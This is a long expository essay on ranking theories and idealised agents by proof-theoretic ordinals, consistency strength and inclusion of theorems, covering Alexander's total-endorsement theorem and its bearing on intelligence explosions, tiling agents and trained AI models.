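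Yet N can't prove that PA is consistent, which Z can do easily. N's extra fact about e doesn't help, because if "notation" simply meant "number", that fact would be trivial and everything else N knows would still hold. So any theorem of N that doesn't mention notations already follows from PA alone.

Alexander says that his measure doesn't require agents to have any idea what computable ordinals are. An agent may have heard only that some numbers belong to a set called O. This lets his theorems cover more agents, but it also makes an agent's level a poor guide to its understanding.

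An agent that knew the definition of a notation could do more with the fact about e. It could use transfinite induction along the paths from e, much as Gentzen did with ε₀, and this might give it new theorems of arithmetic. How much it gained would depend on the notation as well as the size of the ordinal.

### Artificial notations

The logician Georg Kreisel constructed orderings that show how much can depend on the notation. Beklemishev and Pakhomov present his simplest example, which uses the statement that PA is consistent, meaning that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA. If the statement is true, the whole numbers keep their usual order. Otherwise, all the numbers after n go in reverse order, where n is the smallest number that encodes such a proof.

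PA is consistent, so the exception never applies and the ordering is 0, 1, 2 and so on, with length ω. But anyone who knows that this ordering has no endless descent can conclude that PA is consistent. If PA were inconsistent, the numbers n + 1, n + 2, n + 3 and so on would form an endless descent.

The same trick works for ZF or any other consistent theory. A theory's ordinal therefore can't usefully be defined as the length of the shortest computable ordering along which transfinite induction proves the theory consistent, because every theory of interest would then have the ordinal ω.

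Kreisel also found that every computable ordinal, however large, is the length of some computable ordering along which PA already proves transfinite induction for every arithmetical property. Adding this induction to PA would therefore not let it prove anything new.

Kreisel's first trick also works with Alexander's notations. A program can print notations for 0, 1, 2 and so on while searching for a contradiction in ZF, and print its own text if it finds one. This program is a notation if and only if ZF is consistent. An agent that knows it is a notation therefore knows something PA cannot prove, but the program stands only for ω. Alexander's measure uses only the ordinal, so it counts this knowledge as equal to knowing that L is a notation.

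One response would be to count only natural notations, such as Cantor normal forms, but nobody has a general definition of "natural" that separates them from orderings like Kreisel's. Requiring the ordering to be easy to compute doesn't work, because Beklemishev and Pakhomov give a version of Kreisel's ordering that takes only slightly more than linear time to compute. They also tried allowing only orderings that a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed amount of memory, can recognise. This restriction excludes Kreisel's trick but reaches only the ordinals below ω^ω. A broader class reaches every ordinal below ε₀ but none beyond, and they conclude that the approach does not meet its goals.

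### Turing's progressions

An early attempt to measure mathematical truths by ordinals also failed because of artificial notations. In work published in 1939, Turing considered starting with a theory T and repeatedly adding the statement that the theory so far is consistent. T₁ is T plus "T is consistent", T₂ is T₁ plus "T₁ is consistent", and so on. The theory at stage ω combines all of these, and the theory at stage ω + 1 adds that the theory at stage ω is consistent. Turing hoped to classify theorems by "depth", counting a theorem as deeper if it first appears at a later stage.

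The difficulty begins at stage ω + 1. To say in the language of arithmetic that the theory at stage ω is consistent, we need a program that lists its axioms, and this program depends on our notation for ω. Turing proved that for any program M that never stops, we can choose a notation for ω + 1 so that the theory at that stage proves that M never stops. To do this, we choose the notation for ω so that the theory at stage ω would be inconsistent if M ever stopped. Since M never stops, this theory contains exactly the axioms it should. The axiom added at stage ω + 1 says that this theory is consistent, which implies that M never stops.

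So every truth of this kind has a depth of at most ω + 1, and the classification fails. Turing wrote that his theorem "as usual is of no value", because anyone who accepts the notation has already assumed what they want to prove. In 1962 Solomon Feferman replaced consistency with a stronger principle and obtained every truth of arithmetic in a similar way. Walsh explains that this result has limited value for the same reason. Feferman also showed that a single path through Kleene's notations can yield all these truths, but identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths.

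Turing suggested restricting the notations to a system chosen in advance. This makes the classification meaningful again, but some truths never receive a depth. Lev Beklemishev later developed the idea into another ordinal for theories. It is defined by adding consistency statements to a weak theory of arithmetic in repeated rounds, and it counts how many rounds a given theory can match. Walsh gives its value as ε₀ for PA and ε₀ · 2 for PA plus the statement that PA is consistent. Adding that statement therefore raises this ordinal, although it leaves the usual one unchanged. However, Beklemishev's ordinal needs a fixed system of natural notations, and it is informative only for theories whose theorems these rounds closely match.

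Alexander's measure, by contrast, doesn't need a list of natural notations, and an artificial notation can't raise an agent's score above the ordinal it stands for. For the same reason, the measure leaves out much of what an agent may know.

### Theorem inclusion and consistency strength

Ranking by inclusion takes all of the agents' knowledge into account, but it leaves unranked some pairs that matter to mathematicians. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Inclusion can't rank ZFC (ZF plus the axiom of choice) with this hypothesis added against ZFC with its negation added, because each theory refutes something that the other proves. Hamkins (2022), in *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength*, uses this pair to show why set theorists don't rank theories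 by direct implication.

Logicians usually rank theories by *consistency strength* instead. The ranking is relative to a base theory, such as PA. Theory S is at or below theory T if the base theory proves that T's consistency implies S's. S is strictly below T if, in addition, T is not at or below S. Logicians often show that S is strictly below T by proving the consistency of S within T. If T is consistent and extends the base theory, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem then ensures that T is not at or below S.

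Comparing theories by consistency strength misses many differences that comparing them by inclusion reveals. ZFC plus the continuum hypothesis has the same consistency strength as ZFC plus its negation. PA also has the same consistency strength as PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, so the comparison can fail to distinguish a sound theory from an unsound one. Alexander's measure avoids the problem with PA by requiring agents to be truthful.

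The result also depends on how we describe the theories. Feferman found that different descriptions of the same axioms can give consistency statements that aren't equivalent. But under Alexander's definition, two agents with the same knowledge always have the same level, even if different programs list that knowledge.

### Two theories that change places

The ordinal and consistency strength can put the same two theories in opposite orders. Assume that ZF is consistent, and consider these two extensions of PA:

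- U is PA plus the statement that ZF is consistent.
- V is PA plus transfinite induction up to ε₀.

U has the ordinal ε₀, and V has the larger ordinal ε₁. V proves transfinite induction up to ε₀, and one more step takes it to ε₀ + 1. From there it can use PA's method to reach ω^(ε₀ + 1), then ω raised to that ordinal, and so on. The limit is ε₁, the next ordinal after ε₀ that satisfies ω^α = α. The standard analysis shows that V goes no further.

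But U proves that V is consistent. ZF proves all of V's axioms, and PA can verify this. Any contradiction in V would therefore give a contradiction in ZF, which U's extra axiom rules out.

V doesn't prove that U is consistent. If ZF were inconsistent, PA could prove this, and U would be inconsistent too. So if V proved that U is consistent, it would also prove that ZF is consistent. ZF proves everything that V does, so ZF would prove its own consistency, which is impossible if ZF is consistent.

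Inclusion doesn't rank the two theories, because only U proves that ZF is consistent and only V proves transfinite induction up to ε₀. A narrower form of inclusion, which compares only theorems of the form "this program never stops", ranks U above V. Suppose V proves that a program never stops. Then ZF proves it too. If the program did stop, ZF would also prove that it stops and would be inconsistent. This argument can be formalized in U. Since U also proves that ZF is consistent, it proves that the program never stops.

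| Method of comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Proof-theoretic ordinal | V above U (ε₁ against ε₀) |
| Consistency strength | U above V |
| Inclusion of all theorems | Neither above the other |
| Inclusion of theorems that a program never stops | U above V |

These results are all correct. The ordinal measures how far a theory can go in proving that descents end, and V goes further. Consistency strength concerns which theories are free of contradictions, and U proves this for a much stronger theory. If one mathematician knew only what U proves and another knew only what V proves, there would be no obvious reason to use the ordinal to decide which was more able.

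### Whether natural theories form a line

Consistency strength does not put all theories in a line the way ordinals are ordered, which makes it a less attractive way to rank agents. Hamkins reviews a construction of an arithmetical statement such that adding it to PA and adding its negation to PA give theories with incomparable consistency strengths. He also shows that if one extension of PA is strictly stronger than another, there are two theories between them that are incomparable with each other. There are infinite sequences of consistent theories in which each is strictly weaker than the one before.

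The standard examples use sentences that refer to their own proofs, and many logicians dismiss them as artificial. The theories that mathematicians have studied for other reasons range from weak fragments of arithmetic through PA to ZF and its extensions by *large cardinal axioms*, which assert that very large infinite sets exist. But any two of these theories are generally comparable, and nobody has found an endless descent among them. Walsh points out that this holds even for extensions of set theory that contradict each other.

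*A robust proof-theoretic well-ordering* (Walsh 2022) reports that ordering natural theories by consistency strength gives the same result as ordering them by inclusion of their theorems of the form "this program never stops", although the two orders differ in general. If this pattern is real, natural theories never contradict each other about arithmetic. An agent with stronger natural axioms could then prove every statement of this form that an agent with weaker ones could, and we could rank the two without ordinals.

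*The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) uses the pattern to argue that we should extend PA with the statement that PA is consistent rather than with its negation, but acknowledges that the pattern is an empirical phenomenon and not a theorem. Walsh allows that it might even be an illusion caused by having too few examples. Nobody can prove the general claim as it stands, because "natural" has no precise definition.

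Hamkins tries to find counterexamples that are natural, or nearly so. One group uses ordinary statements about a program that searches the theorems of a strong theory for a proof that its own behaviour doesn't match some finite table of inputs and outputs. If the program finds such a proof, it follows that table exactly, which contradicts the proof. So if the theory is consistent, the program never finds one and never halts. For the same reason, the theory can't rule out any table, so as far as it can prove, the program might halt on any finite set of inputs. Hamkins shows that the statements "this program halts on input 0", "this program halts on input 1" and so on are all incomparable in consistency strength.

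These statements are false, so no truthful agent would know them. But Hamkins also shows that there are pairs of true statements, each to the effect that a particular program never halts, with incomparable consistency strengths. He extends the result to other undecidable problems, such as whether a given set of polygonal tiles can cover the plane. Two truthful agents could therefore start from PA and each learn a different statement from such a pair, and consistency strength would not rank them.

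But this doesn't happen for every undecidable problem. Hamkins asked whether it did, and Uri Andrews constructed an undecidable set of numbers for which any two statements of the form "n is not in the set" can be compared in consistency strength. His set contains all fractions smaller than a certain real number, which no program can compute but a program can approximate from below. If a fraction is not in this set, then no larger fraction is in it either, so one of any two such statements implies the other.

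Hamkins's other main examples are *cautious* theories. We get one by listing the axioms of ZFC but stopping if we ever find a proof in ZFC that ZFC is inconsistent. If no such proof exists, we list all the axioms. Hamkins argues that sensible people would actually do this, and that this makes the theory natural. Yet its consistency strength is strictly lower than that of ZFC, because ZFC cannot rule out that the list stops after finitely many axioms, and ZFC proves that any finite number of its own axioms are consistent. A more cautious version, in which we also stop if we find a proof that such a proof exists, has lower strength still. Repeating this step gives an endless descent.

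*The pattern of consistency strength for membership in a computably enumerable set* (2026) repeats this case and adds that all these theories are presentations of ZFC, although ZFC can't prove it. This makes them less of a problem for comparing agents. An agent that lists the theorems of ZFC knows the same things as one that lists the theorems of ZFC's cautious version, so Alexander's measure and inclusion both treat the two as equal. The cautious theories show that consistency strength compares descriptions of theories, which is a good reason not to use it for agents that are only sets of statements, but they don't show that two agents with natural axioms would know incomparable things.

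The dispute also covers how small the steps between natural theories can be. Sy-David Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann proposed a natural theory strictly between PA and PA plus its consistency statement. It adds to PA a statement of "slow consistency", which asserts that larger and larger fragments of PA are consistent, but only as far as an extremely fast-growing function has values. Walsh is not convinced that this is natural. With Antonio Montalbán, he proved that no computable way of strengthening statements always gives a result strictly between the original statement and that statement plus its consistency, if stronger inputs never give weaker results. This condition is at least precise, and Hamkins similarly argues that logicians should stop appealing to naturalness and say exactly which features they want.

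*Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (Pakhomov and Walsh, 2018) relates a theory's ordinal to which other theories it can prove sound, meaning that every statement of a certain class that they prove is true. The class consists of statements that every set of numbers has some arithmetical property, and it includes all claims that an ordering has no endless descent. Among sound theories that extend ACA₀, a basic theory of numbers and sets of numbers, there is no endless sequence in which each proves that the next is sound, so each has an ordinal rank. For sound extensions of a somewhat stronger theory, this rank equals the usual proof-theoretic ordinal.

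This gives the ordinal a clearer meaning and helps explain why the consistency of ZF adds nothing to it. A theory gains rank by proving that other theories are right about endless descents. ZF's consistency means only that it never contradicts itself, and a consistent theory can still be wrong. A higher-ranked theory also doesn't necessarily prove that a lower-ranked one is right.

Other work extends this approach. *Characterizations of ordinal analysis* (2022) uses modified versions of consistency strength and inclusion, which do put theories in a line without endless descents, to characterise the order that the usual ordinals give. Jeon and Walsh's *Generalized ordinal analysis and reflection principles in set theory* (2023) obtains similar hierarchies from principles of set theory. *A Reflection Calculus for Bar Induction and the Linearity of Consistency Strength Ordering* (2026) proves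 that consistency strength itself puts a particular class of theories above ACA₀ in a line without endless descents. Within this class, it agrees exactly with the ranking by which theories prove others right. A class with this property can't contain counterparts of both U and V, because U's counterpart would prove that V's is consistent without proving that V's is right about endless descents.

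## When one agent knows another's code and trusts its knowledge

Suppose agent A can write programs that list what agent B knows, and A also knows that everything B knows is true. Alexander says that A then *totally endorses* B, a relation that resembles one theory proving another correct. His main theorem is that A must have a higher ordinal level than B.

### Total endorsement

The exact definition has two conditions:

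- *A knows that B is truthful.* For every statement φ in the language, A knows "if B knows φ, then φ". If φ has a blank for a number, A knows that this holds for every number.
- *A knows codes for B.* For every formula φ(x) with one blank, x, there is a program n such that A knows "for every number x, B knows φ(x) if and only if n prints x".

For example, if φ(x) is "x is an ordinal notation", the program n prints exactly the notations that B knows. A may use a different program for each formula, so it doesn't need a single program that lists all of B's knowledge.

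Alexander's 2020 paper describes how an agent A that has B's source code can write these programs. A writes a general program that simulates any given agent waking up in an empty room with orders to list notations forever, and then pastes B's source code into it. A never has to run the result, so it doesn't matter if simulating B would take A far too long.

The theorem also requires A to know that a program is a notation if all its outputs are notations. Alexander calls this "rudimentary knowledge of ordinals". The requirement is very weak, because an agent can know this rule without knowing what notations are for.

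### The theorem and its proof

Suppose A totally endorses B. The proof that A ranks above B goes as follows:

1. By the condition on codes, there is a program e such that A knows this: for every x, B knows that x is a notation if and only if e prints x.
2. A knows that B is truthful. So A knows that whenever B knows that x is a notation, x is a notation.
3. It follows that everything e prints is a notation. A's knowledge is deductively closed, so A knows this as well.
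4. A knows that a program is a notation if all its outputs are. So A knows that e is a notation.
5. A is truthful, so e really does print exactly the programs that B knows to be notations. As in Alexander's proof that every such agent has a level, e therefore stands for B's level.
6. A thus knows a notation for B's level, and A's own level is greater than every ordinal for which it knows a notation.

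For example, the agent F knows notations only for the finite ordinals, and its level is ω. If A totally endorses F, A can write a program that prints F's notations, and A knows that this program is a notation. The program stands for ω, so A's level is at least ω + 1, even if nobody has shown A the loop L.

The proof uses all three axioms of knowledge for A, since it relies on both deductive closure and truthfulness. But it uses only a small part of total endorsement, because A needs to know B's code and trust B's knowledge only for notations. A also doesn't need to know that it is truthful itself, so the theorem could, as Alexander notes, cover agents that doubt their own truthfulness.

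A knows everything B knows if we also assume that whenever a program prints a number, A knows that it does. This assumption is modest, because a record of the run up to that point is a proof. Suppose B knows a statement φ. We can give φ a blank by adding "and x = x", and the condition on codes then supplies a program that prints 0 exactly when B knows φ. A knows that this program prints 0, so A knows that B knows φ. Since A trusts B's knowledge, A also knows φ.

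The converse of the theorem is false. The agent G, which knows everything F knows and also that L is a notation, ranks above F. But G starts only from facts about notations and has no information about F, so it doesn't endorse F.

### No endless chain of endorsement

There is no infinite sequence of agents in which each totally endorses the next, at least among agents that know the rule about notations. By the theorem, their levels would form an infinite descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible. Agents also can't totally endorse one another in a circle, because going round it forever would give such a sequence.

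This corollary should interest even readers who reject the ordinal level as a measure of intelligence, because its statement involves neither ordinals nor intelligence. The level is only a tool in the proof, much as ordinals are in the proof that Goodstein sequences end.

Sequences of endorsement can still go up forever. For any ordering of the whole numbers that a program can list and that has no endless descent, there are machines, one for each number, such that each machine knows the codes of all the machines and the truthfulness of those below it in the ordering. Alexander (2018) reports this result, from his dissertation, in *A machine that knows its own code*.

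We can apply this to the order 1, 2, 3, … with 0 at the end. Machine 0 endorses all the others, so a chain can run from machine 0 to machine 1,000,000 and then down one machine at a time. The corollary guarantees that every such chain ends, but doesn't limit how long a chain from machine 0 can be.

### What an agent can know about itself

William Reinhardt proved in 1985 that no mechanical agent of this idealised kind can know both its own code and its own truthfulness. In Alexander's terms, no such agent totally endorses itself. This follows from the theorem, since no agent can rank above itself, but we can also prove it without ordinals.

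Suppose A knew both things. Then A would know a program e that prints exactly those programs that A knows never stop. Let M be a program that runs e and stops if e ever prints M. (A program can obtain its own text, so we can write such an M.) A could then reason as follows:

- If A knows that M never stops, then e prints M, so M stops. But A is truthful, so M also never stops. This is a contradiction, so A doesn't know that M never stops.
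- Since A doesn't know this, e never prints M, and so M never stops.

A has now proved that M never stops, so A knows it. But then e prints M, and M stops. A would therefore know a falsehood, which contradicts its truthfulness.

People often shorten Reinhardt's result to "a machine cannot know its own code". Alexander points out that this assumes the machine knows it is truthful. The impossibility disappears if we weaken either the machine's knowledge of its code or its knowledge of its truthfulness.

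Timothy Carlson weakened the condition that the agent knows its own code. He proved in 2000, as Reinhardt had conjectured, that a truthful agent can know that it is truthful and also know that it is a machine, meaning that some program lists its knowledge, without knowing which program. In Reinhardt's impossible case, the agent knows that a particular program lists its knowledge. Carlson's proof relies on deep results about the structure of the ordinals.

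Alexander dropped the requirement that the machine know its own truthfulness, and constructed a machine that knows exactly which program it is. For each number n, he started with a set of axioms containing Peano arithmetic, basic facts about the machine's knowledge (such as its deductive closure), and the claim that program n lists exactly what the machine knows. He then added that the machine knows each of these axioms, and defined its knowledge as everything that follows from the enlarged set.

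By a theorem of Kleene's, there is at least one n for which program n lists exactly the consequences of the axioms that mention n. With this n, all the axioms are true, and so is everything the machine knows. With a badly chosen n, the claim about program n is false, because that program lists something else. The machine knows its own code because its code is in the axioms. The axioms don't include the principle that everything the machine knows is true, and by Reinhardt's result they can't imply it.

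| Result | Does the agent know it is truthful? | What does it know about its program? | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinhardt | Yes | Which program it is | No |
| Carlson | Yes | Only that there is one | Yes |
| Alexander | No | Which program it is | Yes |

Alexander wants to apply such results to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means roughly a machine that can understand and attempt any reasonable task. He warns that only the impossibility results carry over automatically. If no knowing agent can do something, no suitably idealised AGI can. But the machines that Carlson and Alexander constructed might not be AGIs, so they are only evidence of what an AGI could know about itself.

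### Chains of theories

Alexander's corollary closely resembles Pakhomov and Walsh's result that there is no infinite sequence of sound theories extending ACA₀ in which each theory proves that the next is sound. Here, a theory is sound if the statements it proves about every set of numbers are true. The statement that a program is a notation is essentially of this kind, because it means that every path of outputs ends.

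Pakhomov and Walsh don't need ordinals for the proof. Let D be the statement that there is an endless sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, … of this kind, starting from a sound theory. They show that ACA₀ plus D would prove its own consistency:

1. If we drop T₀, we still have a sequence that starts with T₁ and in which each theory proves that the next is sound. Let E be the statement that there is such a sequence.
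2. E says that there is a set of numbers with a certain arithmetical property, and E is true. A sound theory can't refute a true statement of this form, so T₀ plus E is consistent.
3. T₀ proves that T₁ is sound. Together with E, this gives D, with T₁ as the new starting point. So T₀ plus E proves D, and ACA₀ plus D must be consistent.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. ACA₀ therefore refutes D, and there is no such sequence.

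Whether a chain of theories can be endless depends on how much each theory proves about the next. If each only has to prove that the next is consistent, there are endless chains, even among theories whose theorems are all true. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently found that a program can list an endless chain of consistent theories in which each proves the next consistent.

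We can build a chain of true theories as follows, assuming that ZF is consistent. Let PA₀ be Peano arithmetic (PA), and let each PAₘ₊₁ be PA plus the statement that PAₘ is consistent. For each n, let Tₙ be PA plus this axiom: "if k is the smallest number that encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then PAₖ₋ₙ is consistent". There is no such k, so the axiom is true. Tₙ can prove that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent by considering two cases:

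- If ZF is consistent, then so is Tₙ₊₁, because ZF proves all its axioms.
- If ZF is inconsistent, there is such a k, and Tₙ can check that it is larger than n + 1. By Tₙ's axiom, PAₖ₋ₙ is consistent. But PAₖ₋ₙ assumes that PAₖ₋ₙ₋₁ is consistent, and this is what Tₙ₊₁'s axiom says about k. So PAₖ₋ₙ proves all the axioms of Tₙ₊₁, which must therefore be consistent too.

The theories count down from k, but k doesn't exist, so the chain never ends. PA can prove that each link holds, but it can't prove that all of them do, because it can't rule out that some n reaches k. This limit is unavoidable, because by another theorem of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay, which Walsh cites, no program lists an endless chain of consistent extensions of PA for which PA proves that all the links hold.

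Pakhomov and Walsh also studied conditions between consistency and soundness about every set of numbers. In each row of the table, every theory in the chain is right about that row's statements and proves that the next theory is right about them too.

| Kind of statement | Endless chains |
|---|---|
| "This program never stops" | A program can list one |
| "This program stops on every input" | A program can list one |
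| "Every program on this list prints only finitely many numbers" | No program can list one |
| "This ordering has no endless descent" | None exist |

A theory is consistent exactly when every program it proves never stops does run forever. For statements that a program stops on every input, Pakhomov and Walsh built a chain of theories with a false axiom, which they chose so that it implies no false statement of this kind. Walsh left open whether, for the kind of statement in the third row, there is a chain that a program could find by guessing each theory and revising each guess finitely many times.

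Alexander's corollary might seem to conflict with the endless descending chains in work by Albert Visser and in Kripke's *Ungroundedness in Tarskian Languages* (2019). He replies that those constructions work only for weaker languages. His agents understand the predicate "is an ordinal notation", which no formula of ordinary arithmetic can define.

### The argument against an intelligence explosion

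An *intelligence explosion* would occur if a machine could design a more intelligent machine, which could design a still more intelligent one, and so on. Alexander uses his theorem to argue that this is less likely than it seems:

1. If a machine designs a successor, it presumably knows the successor's code.
2. If it wants the successor to be intelligent, it will design it not to believe mathematical falsehoods. So it knows that the successor is truthful, at least about mathematics.
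3. The designer therefore totally endorses the successor, and by the theorem it ranks above it.
4. Even if we don't accept the ranking as a measure of intelligence, the corollary shows that this process can't continue forever.

He states this conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. At one point he says only that an explosion is not a foregone conclusion, and at another that the corollary seems to "disprove, or at least severely limit" the possibility of one.

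The argument is valid if the designer meets both conditions, and it still holds if the design involves randomness. Suppose the designer knows that its successor will be one of several machines but doesn't know which. If the designer knows that the successor will be truthful whichever machine it is, then the designer knows that all of the machines are truthful, so it ranks above all of them.

The second premise is the weakest, because a designer can build a truthful successor without knowing that it is truthful. Suppose a designer knows exactly what F knows and writes G's code by adding "L is a notation" to its own starting statements. The designer knows G's code completely, and G is truthful. But the designer doesn't know that L is a notation, so it doesn't know that G is truthful, and G ranks above it. Alexander's families of machines also include machines that know the codes of those above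 them but don't know that those machines are truthful.

An even simpler example is a machine that knows its own code and prints a copy of itself, which has the same level as the original. Alexander accepts this, but points out that the machine can't know that the copy is truthful, because it would then know that it is truthful itself.

So a designer can build a higher-ranked successor, but only by taking a risk that its own knowledge doesn't justify. This limits how certain the designer can be, but it doesn't make improvement unlikely. The designer could test many candidates and keep those that made no mistakes. It would have good evidence that they were truthful, though not the knowledge the theorem requires.

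Alexander considers the objection that a successor can learn from the world after its designer has finished. He replies that the successor has made only finitely many observations by any given time, and we could tell the designer what they were. But then we are comparing the successor with a better-informed designer. Suppose the successor learns from a trustworthy mathematics book that a certain program is a notation. The designer can endorse the successor now only if it also learns that this is true. The theorem ranks the designer with this added knowledge above the successor, but the successor may still rank above the designer as it was when it designed the successor.

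The same change also keeps the comparisons from forming a descending chain. If we inform the first machine about the second machine's observations, the first ranks above the second. If we then inform the second about the third machine's observations, the second ranks above the third. But the informed second machine isn't the one the first machine endorsed, and it may rank above the first.

A successor that ranks below its designer can still be more useful. Alexander says it may be faster and do better in environments where time matters. He compares such descendants to the hydra in a mathematical game, which grows new heads as a player cuts them off but always dies in the end. Similarly, he argues, descendants might seem more practical at first while their knowledge declines.

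But the decline is only in what the agents would know after unlimited time. A designer that meets the theorem's conditions and can follow what programs print already knows everything its successor will ever know. Even so, the successor might find in a day what would take the designer a million years. People who discuss an intelligence explosion usually care about what machines can do in a limited time, which the theorem does not restrict.

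The corollary also allows a chain of endorsements to last for a trillion generations, with each successor faster than the one before.

### Makers that collaborate

Alexander points out a loophole for machines that work together. Suppose X and X′ each write part of the code for a new machine, Y, and keep their parts secret from each other. If they trust each other, both may know that Y is truthful. But neither knows Y's full code, so the theorem doesn't prevent Y from ranking above both.

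Alexander's 2020 paper develops this into a "Knight-Darwin law" for AGIs. The original law, a principle of biology named after Andrew Knight and Charles Darwin, says that in any infinite line of organisms, each a parent of the next, some organism must have more than one parent. In Alexander's version, if each machine in an infinite line helps to create the next and knows that the next is truthful, then some of the machines must have more than one maker. This assumes that a lone maker always knows the code of what it makes.

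Two agents can together make an agent with a higher level than either of them. For example, let X be the agent G, which has level ω + 1. Let X′ know the notations for the finite ordinals and the rule that if p is a notation, so is the program that prints p and stops. Its level is ω. If they make an agent Y that knows everything that follows from their combined knowledge, Y has G's knowledge plus this rule, so its level is ω · 2.

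If X could see all of Y's code and knew that Y was truthful, X would learn the rule and rise above Y. Keeping the code secret prevents this but adds nothing to Y's abilities. In both cases, combining what two agents know produces an agent that ranks higher than either did at the start. That agent may be the child or one of its parents.

Collaboration doesn't help if the makers have too much in common. Suppose a single machine, X₀, made both X and X′ and can work out Y's code and truthfulness from theirs. Then X₀ totally endorses Y and ranks above it. Alexander suggests there may be similar laws about lone grandparents. He also speculates that creating only one AGI would limit how far it could reproduce, while a variety of AGIs could create further ones together. These speculations depend on the premises of his original argument, including that makers know the machines they create are truthful.

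### Tiling agents

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a closely related problem in 2013: how to design *tiling agents*, which approve the construction of successors similar to themselves. In their basic model, an agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action serves its goal.

Suppose such an agent reasons in a theory T and is considering a successor that also reasons in T. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs the general principle that if T proves an action serves the goal, then the action does serve the goal. But Löb's theorem shows that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T already proves φ. If T proved this for every φ, it would prove every statement, including false ones. So the agent can approve only successors whose theories T can prove sound, and these are weaker than T.

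This is much the same decline as in Alexander's theorem, but Yudkowsky and Herreshoff saw it as a flaw in the formal model of self-trust that researchers should try to fix, not as evidence that machines can't improve themselves.

The chain T₀, T₁, T₂, … suggests one way to avoid the problem, and Herreshoff devised a sequence of theories with a similar purpose. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, and a consistent theory that includes PA is always right when it proves that a program never stops. An agent that reasons in Tₙ can therefore trust a successor that reasons in Tₙ₊₁ about any goal of the form "this never happens", such as never causing a certain kind of accident. The line of successors can go on forever, with each theory weaker in consistency strength than the one before but none weaker than PA. All the theories have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, ε₀, because each adds only a true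 statement of arithmetic to PA.

Alexander's corollary applies if a designer must be certain that its successor is right about notations, but not if the designer only needs to be certain that the successor won't do certain things.

Goals of the form "this will happen some day" are harder to handle. Suppose the goal is to press a button at some point. An agent may leave the button alone because it trusts its successor to make sure the button gets pressed. If the successor and every later agent reason the same way, no agent ever presses it. Researchers call this the *procrastination paradox*.

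### Trained systems

AI developers already use their models to help write code for later models, but Alexander's theorem doesn't apply to this work. Current models sometimes output false statements and can fail to draw simple conclusions from their own statements, so they don't meet his conditions for having an ordinal level.

A trained model is a large file of numbers and a program that runs it, and the developer has both, so access to the code isn't the main difficulty. But no one can know that a model is truthful if it isn't, so no maker totally endorses it, and developers rely on testing instead. These models also have no single maker, because they depend on the work of many people and on text that many more people wrote. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect models to become weaker or stronger from one generation to the next.

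## Ranking agents by what they can prove about halting programs

Whether a program is an ordinal notation is an abstract question. Logicians also compare theories by what they prove about when programs halt, and these comparisons apply to any truthful mechanical agent, because such an agent's knowledge forms a theory. Agents that know a little arithmetic all prove that the same programs halt on a given input. But they can differ in which stronger claims they prove, such as that a program halts on every input or that it never halts.

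### How fast provably total functions grow

A function is *provably total* in a theory if the theory proves that some program for the function stops on every input. Stronger theories can prove this for faster-growing functions.

Logicians measure growth with the *fast-growing hierarchy*, a family of functions with one level for each ordinal up to some limit. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* defines the standard version up to ε₀. If we write h(α, n) for the value of the level-α function at n, the rules are:

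- h(0, n) = n + 1.
- To get h(α + 1, n), start from n and apply the level-α function n times.
- If α is a limit ordinal, fix a sequence of smaller ordinals that approaches it. Then h(α, n) is h(β, n), where β is member number n of the sequence.

Level 1 adds 1 to n a total of n times, which doubles it. Level 2 doubles n a total of n times, which gives n · 2ⁿ.

| n | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
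|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 2,048 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 24 | a number with about 121 million digits |

To get the last entry, we apply level 2 three times, starting from 3. This gives 24, then 402,653,184, and then a number with about 121 million digits.

The sequence for ω is 0, 1, 2, …, so h(ω, n) = h(n, n). This function eventually overtakes every finite level. Level ω + 1 applies it repeatedly, and the hierarchy continues this way up to ε₀.

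Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove that the function at each level below ε₀ is total, but not the function at level ε₀ itself. It can prove the lower levels total because it has transfinite induction up to any fixed α below ε₀, and if all the levels before some β are total, then so is level β. By a theorem that *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* cites from Wilfried Buchholz and Stanley Wainer, every function that PA proves total eventually stays below some level α < ε₀. The function at level ε₀ eventually overtakes all the lower levels, so PA can't prove it total, although we could write a short program for it.

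Unless a function takes too long to compute, PA can prove that some program for it always stops. Suppose a program p always finishes within h(α, n) steps for some α below ε₀, but PA can't prove that p always stops. We can write another program that computes h(α, n), runs p for that many steps, and then stops regardless. This program computes the same function as p, and PA proves that it stops on every input.

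### Two axioms about ZF

If the set theory ZF is consistent, adding its consistency to PA as an axiom gives no new provably total functions. Suppose PA with this axiom proves that a program p stops on every input. Let p′ be a program that runs p while searching for a contradiction in ZF, and stops with output 0 if it finds one. PA can prove without the axiom that p′ always stops, because p stops if ZF is consistent and the search finds a contradiction if it isn't. Since we assume ZF is consistent, the search never succeeds, and p′ computes the same function as p. PA can therefore prove this function total without the axiom, using p′ instead of p.

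The same argument works for any true axiom stating that some program never halts. Much the same argument shows that learning that ZF is consistent does not raise an agent's ordinal level.

The axiom "every halting claim ZF proves is true" does add new functions. A halting claim is a claim that a particular program stops on a particular input. The axiom is stronger than the claim that ZF is consistent, because a consistent theory can still prove false halting claims.

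Let W be PA plus the new axiom, which we assume is true. Let D be a program that, on input n, goes through the first n proofs in ZF. Whenever one of them proves that some program stops on every input, D runs that program on n. Once all these runs finish, D outputs a number greater than any of their results.

W proves that D always stops. If ZF proves that a program stops on every input, it also proves that the program stops on input n, and by the new axiom the program does stop on n. But ZF can't prove that D's function is total. If proof number k in ZF showed that some program for this function always stops, D would run that program on input k and output a larger number than the program did, which is impossible because both compute the same function.

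The new axiom is itself a claim that a program stops on every input. The program takes a ZF proof that some program stops, and runs that program until it stops. The consistency of ZF is only the claim that one search never stops.

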